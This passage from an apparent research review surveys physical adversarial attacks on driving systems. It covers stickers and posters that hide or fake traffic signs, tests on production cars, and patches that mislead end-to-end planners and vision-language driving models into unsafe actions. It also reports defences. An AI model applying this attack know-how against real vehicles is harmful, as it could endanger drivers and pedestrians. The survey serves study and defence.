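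That same month, another group put just two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*). YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was very close, at about 3 to 4 feet according to the team's blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017). The note reported no frame counts, and the team withheld the algorithm.

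The full paper followed in 2018. In early attempts, Eykholt and colleagues found that a perturbation stopped working when the sign moved to a different part of the image, which was consistent with the Illinois group's argument about shifting boxes. They solved this by moving and rotating the sign at random during the optimization, an approach close to EOT. They also targeted only the stop-sign score, as the Illinois group had planned.

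They began each recording 30 feet from the sign and stopped when it had left the picture. These are the shares of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The Faster R-CNN figures come from a transfer attack, since the team optimized the signs only against YOLO. The attack transferred well in the laboratory but much less well outdoors, where the stickers hid the sign from the detector in fewer than one frame in five.

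These rates somewhat favour the attack because they count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed even a clean sign. In their 2017 classifier tests, many of the same researchers counted a success only if the model labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position. The version of Faster R-CNN they used also reported an object only at 80% confidence or more, which makes a sign easier to hide. On the other hand, the stickers worked least well when the sign was partly out of the picture, by which time a car would be passing it.

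The paper also includes a first attempt at an appearing attack, which makes a system detect a sign that is not there. The team put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary.

### ShapeShifter and wider ranges

Chen and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Intel, adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN. At each step they placed the altered sign on a random background at a random size and rotation, then optimized it against the labels in all the regions the detector proposed. They left the white lettering unchanged so people could still read the sign. They designed two patterns to produce a chosen label, "person" for one and "sports ball" for the other, and a third to cause any error. They made a stronger, more conspicuous version and a weaker one of each pattern.

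The group photographed the signs indoors from 15 positions like those in the 2017 classifier tests. The strong "person" sign fooled the detector from 14 positions, and the detector labeled it "person" from 13. The weak version fooled it from only two. All three strong signs failed at 60 degrees, an angle the researchers had not simulated.

The drive-by tests are the most convincing of this period because they used a real stop sign as a control. The researchers put it next to an altered one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph from about 200 feet away. Over three drives and 1,217 frames, Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame and recognised the altered one as a stop sign in one. In most of the other frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood. It labelled the "person" sign a person in 190 of 405 frames and the "sports ball" sign a sports ball in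 about 160 of 445. The majority vote that the Illinois group had proposed would not have identified the altered signs as stop signs.

The signs were far less effective against other models. Chen and his co-authors ran the indoor photographs through seven other detectors, including versions of Faster R-CNN built on different networks. Six of the seven detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the strong untargeted sign. The "person" sign was more effective, but the number of detections ranged from 1 to 15 out of 15, depending on the model. Chen and his co-authors also noted that their signs were conspicuous, and that a real vehicle probably would not use an off-the-shelf detector trained to recognise objects such as sports balls.

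In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) extended the tests to distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. They compared this with 12 metres and 15 degrees for ShapeShifter, but those figures cover only ShapeShifter's indoor photographs, not its drives from 200 feet away. On a straight road at 30 km/h, their stickers kept YOLO v3 from detecting a stop sign in 72% of frames.

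Their results also support what the Illinois group had said about context. On a sign mounted on a pole, the stickers worked in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. Without the pole, the outdoor figure rose to 76.6%. The detector was trained on stop signs on poles by roads, and a sign in that setting is harder to hide than the same sign in a laboratory. Success rates from tests indoors or without the pole will therefore tend to be too high.

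### What a frame count leaves out

By 2019 several groups had used printed objects to hide stop signs from standard detectors, in tests outdoors and from a moving car. The October claim no longer held, but the difficulties behind it were real. The perturbations were large and visible, and they often failed on detectors the attacker had not studied. Researchers have continued to test such attacks on newer detectors, including YOLOv8 in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025).

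The percentage of frames in which a detector misses a sign does not show when in the approach the misses occurred. Suppose a car takes a majority vote over every five frames, and the detector misses the sign in 63.5% of them, as YOLO did with the stickers outdoors. If the misses are random, any five frames have about a one-in-four chance of containing at least three detections, and the car will very probably detect the sign within the first 60 frames. If the misses all come first and the car approaches at a steady speed from 30 feet, it will not detect the sign until it is about 11 feet away.

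The evidence points towards the second pattern. Faster R-CNN missed the extreme Illinois sign at far and medium distances and usually found it close up. Zhao and colleagues likewise hid the sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15 metres. A late detection matters more at higher speeds. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road. Eykholt and colleagues started filming at 9 metres, where a car at that speed would already be too close to stop.

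## Tests on complete driving systems and cars on sale

A car's detector passes its results to a tracker, which links detections of the same object over time, so the car does not act on single frames. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller works the brakes and steering. An attack succeeds at the component level if the vision model errs on single frames, and at the system level if the whole vehicle then behaves or reports wrongly. The drives described so far, including the one in Illinois, measured only component-level success.

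### Stop signs in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much results at the two levels can differ. They printed full-size stop signs with published attacks on them, put them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m. They used the videos to calculate how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with software randomly deleting detections to match the measured rates.

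The highest-scoring attack, on YOLO v2, hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average. Yet none of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line in any run, because the tracker always registered the sign before the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop. One attack on YOLO v3 hid the sign in 53.1% of frames overall, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

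The 71.2% figure makes the attack look more effective than it was, because it is an average over the nine distance ranges and YOLO v2 detected no clean signs beyond 20 m. The same average for the clean sign works out at 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. An attack on YOLO v5 had a clearer effect, cutting detection from 89% to 48% at 25 to 30 m and from 52% to 4% at 30 to 35 m, but it made almost no difference between 5 and 20 m.

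How much this matters depends on the brakes. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop when braking hard at 6 m/s², and 36 m when braking gently at 3.4 m/s². The same YOLO v5 attack caused no violations with hard braking, but with gentle braking it caused them in up to half of the runs, depending on the tracker's settings. These violations were partly due to the detector's poor performance at long range, since at 35 to 40 m it found even a clean sign in only a quarter of frames.

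Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to target the distances at which a detection still affects whether the car stops in time. Over six combinations of attack, detector and speed, violations rose from zero to an average of 72% of runs, so the increase of "around 70%" in the abstract is in percentage points. The redesigned YOLO v5 attack caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. Violations increased with speed because a faster car has to start braking from farther away, where the pattern worked best.

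The rest of the system does not always compensate for a detector's errors. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from the detector led the simulated car to hit one in 47% of runs, and in 82% after the pattern was redesigned.

The signs in these tests were physical, but the attacks were white-box and the moving car was simulated. The random deletions also treated each frame as independent. Baidu's Apollo driving software drops an object after six consecutive misses. If a detector finds a sign in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in six given frames in a row is one in a million. Real misses tend to cluster, so the simulation probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

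### Four cars on a car-park roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a largely overlapping group (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then tested cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four cars from a published shortlist of five: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not disclose which four they used or which result came from which car.

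One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave the group five functions to attack. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, one by Eykholt and colleagues, one by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack called FTE. They built each attack on two models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations across the five functions. All were transfer attacks, since the group had no access to the models inside the cars. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away, and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when it should have.

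The cars displayed the clean signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The other 28 never hid it. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer attacks. FTE, whose creators had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, failed every time.

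The reproduced attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were built for, so poor reproduction does not explain the failures. Each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in twenty. But 84 failures across 28 combinations make a high general success rate very unlikely.

Wang and colleagues estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales by the five shortlisted brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in every model. The researchers also checked only the dashboard display, so their tests do not show whether any car would have braked or changed speed.

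### Cars that store a sign until they pass it

The group found that some cars kept a sign in memory after it disappeared, which might explain the failures. With each car parked, they showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every trial. They cleared the stop-sign display or showed the new speed limit only as they passed the place where the sign had stood. An ordinary tracker typically drops a lost object within about three seconds. The fourth car did not retain the sign.

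To fool a car with this memory, a hiding attack has to work over the whole approach, while an appearing attack needs to work only once. Wang and colleagues expressed this by dividing the approach into *m* stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to store a sign. Let *h*ⱼ be the chance that an attack hides a real sign in stretch *j*, and *a*ⱼ the chance that the car registers a false sign there. If the stretches are independent,

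$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j \qquad P(\text{false sign stored}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

If there are ten stretches, an attack that hides a sign in each with probability 0.9 hides it in all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An attack that makes a false sign appear in each with probability 0.1 succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The hiding attack is therefore less likely to succeed overall, even though it is nine times as likely to succeed on any single stretch.

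In practice, failures in neighbouring stretches are correlated because the stretches share the same printed pattern, lighting, background and detector. A pattern that works at 20 m will probably work at 18 m. This correlation raises the chance that a sign stays hidden throughout and lowers the chance that a false one appears at least once. If all ten stretches succeeded or failed together, the probabilities would return to 0.9 and 0.1.

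The low test speed also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. Covering 50 m takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independent of the other seconds, it would hide the sign for the whole approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph and two-thirds of the time at 30 mph. Hiding attacks might therefore work better on an ordinary road than they did on the roof.

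The memory is much better at keeping real signs than the majority vote that the Illinois group proposed in 2017, but much worse at rejecting false ones, because it needs only one brief detection and then ignores every later miss. If a car voted over the ten stretches above, it would almost always miss a real sign that an attack hid in each stretch with probability 0.9. But it would accept the false sign, which has a 0.1 chance of being detected per stretch, only about once in 7,000 approaches.

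Wang and colleagues used their formula to rescore the three hiding attacks in the white-box setting, based on outdoor footage of printed signs at distances of up to 30 m.

| Hiding attack | Average success by frame | Estimated success against memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

For transfer attacks, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. By contrast, an appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues scored 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% as a transfer attack. These estimates assume independence, so they probably understate the success of the hiding attacks and overstate that of the appearing attack.

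The memory cannot explain all the rooftop results, because two attacks fooled a car that had it, while the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. Differences between the cars' detectors must have mattered too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable car's manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or that the car may use an older model, but they could not check either idea from outside the system.

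### False signs on two production cars

If the memory makes appearing attacks easier, they should work well on real cars, and in one test they did. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or advertising but that a detector reads as a traffic sign. To test whether the attack transferred to moving vehicles, they drove two production cars of different brands past the posters, ten times for each set-up, with the poster ahead of the car or off to the side. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a children-crossing sign, in 97% of runs overall. As in the test on the roof, the measure was what the car displayed, and an observer in the back seat watched for the false sign.

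The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the theory about memory but does not prove it, because the cars, signs and attack methods all differed. The new posters were also far more effective on single frames. In digital tests on eight detectors, they succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the older "appearing attack" by Zhao and colleagues.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a false stop sign would make a simulated car stop. Their own pattern stopped the car in all ten runs, while the older attacks stopped it in none. The detector recognised the older pattern by Zhao and colleagues only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on a dashboard, but making a car stop also requires early detection.

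### The option of covering the sign

In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised the more basic objection that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down. This requires no knowledge of the car's software and works from every distance. Later findings strengthen the objection, since covering a sign defeats the car's sign memory, because the car never gets the single detection it needs, while the printed attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations tested on the car-park roof.

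One reply is that other drivers would notice a missing sign and someone would replace it, whereas an altered sign that people can still read might stay up longer and affect only automated cars. That advantage depends on the alteration being inconspicuous, but most of the patterns that worked well on detectors were conspicuous.

The reply is stronger for false signs, because human drivers would also see the crude alternative, a counterfeit sign. Ma and colleagues argue that their posters are less likely to arouse suspicion, do not break traffic rules, and can go on a vehicle or a T-shirt. They tested only part of this, in a survey of 121 people. Of these, 21% took the pattern for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought the pattern was likely to appear in daily life, so the disguise was far from complete.

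### Driving models that plan from images

Some newer systems use an end-to-end planner, which turns camera images into a path for the car without a separate sign detector. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that score a fixed list of possible paths and choose the one with the highest score. They tried to make a dangerous path score highest by digitally placing patches on other vehicles in recorded driving scenes, then used a simulator to check whether the chosen path led to a collision. The attack was white-box, and they did not test it with a printed patch or a moving car.

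| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

These collision rates are more informative than the paper's attack success rates, which count any fall in a planner's driving score as a success. By that measure, even random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases. The optimized patches clearly affected DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug but made little difference to GTRS-DP. The group optimized a patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive, so the rates may be lower on a new road.

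Other experimental systems use a vision-language model, which describes the road in words and recommends an action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on a simulated bus shelter and a motorway billboard. They needed no access to the models' internal workings, but queried a model about 6,000 times for each patch. The three models they tested recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack.

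The errors also lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, sampled half a second apart, so a majority vote over a few frames would probably have accepted the wrong answer. Fernandez and colleagues describe the simulation as closed-loop, meaning that the model's decisions control the car and so change its next input. But they report only the model's recommendations, not whether the car hit anything, so the result is closer to a component-level error than to a crash rate.

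A companion paper by members of the same group, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), tested each model's patches on the other two models. The patches succeeded 58% to 74% of the time, again in simulation and judged by the models' recommendations. The comparison runs had no patch, so they do not show how much of the effect an ordinary bright advertisement would have produced.

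Attacks transferred much less well between the end-to-end planners. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family, and only a modest amount within the family. But they tested this with small changes to every pixel of the camera image, not with patches. How much an attacker needs to know about the target model therefore varies greatly between kinds of system.

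### Defences for driving models

GTRS-Aug's developers trained it on deliberately varied images, which can make a planner less sensitive to changes in its input. These tests do not show that this training protects against patches. Across all the drives, GTRS-Aug lost 7.4% of its driving score, more than GTRS-DP or GTRS-Dense. On one recorded drive, the patch reduced its score by 10.2%, the smallest fall of the four, but the collision rates for that drive are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that it contained only about twelve scenes.

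Bouzidi and colleagues also tried changing the image's colours, smoothing it and adding noise before the planner processed it, again only against pixel-level changes. Smoothing reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44% to 27%, still far above the 0.9% without an attack. None of the filters helped the GTRS planners much.

Filters that look for suspicious patches can remove real signs along with false ones. Ma and colleagues tested three against their posters. NutNet, the most effective, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through. ContraNet, which checks whether an image's content matches the label a model gives it, caught the patterns without text but missed some with text.

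In the companion paper by Fernandez and colleagues, combining several vision-language models reduced the success rate of transferred patches by 8 to 15 percentage points, leaving it at 58% to 64%. This is a small gain for having to run several large models in a car, and it was small because the models often made the same mistake.

Bouzidi and colleagues recommend checking each path before the car follows it, using geometric calculations instead of learned scores to test whether the path leads off the road or into another vehicle. None of the four planners includes such a check, and the group did not test one. The check would also need a reliable source for the positions of other vehicles, because if it relied on the same misleading camera images, it could approve the same dangerous path.
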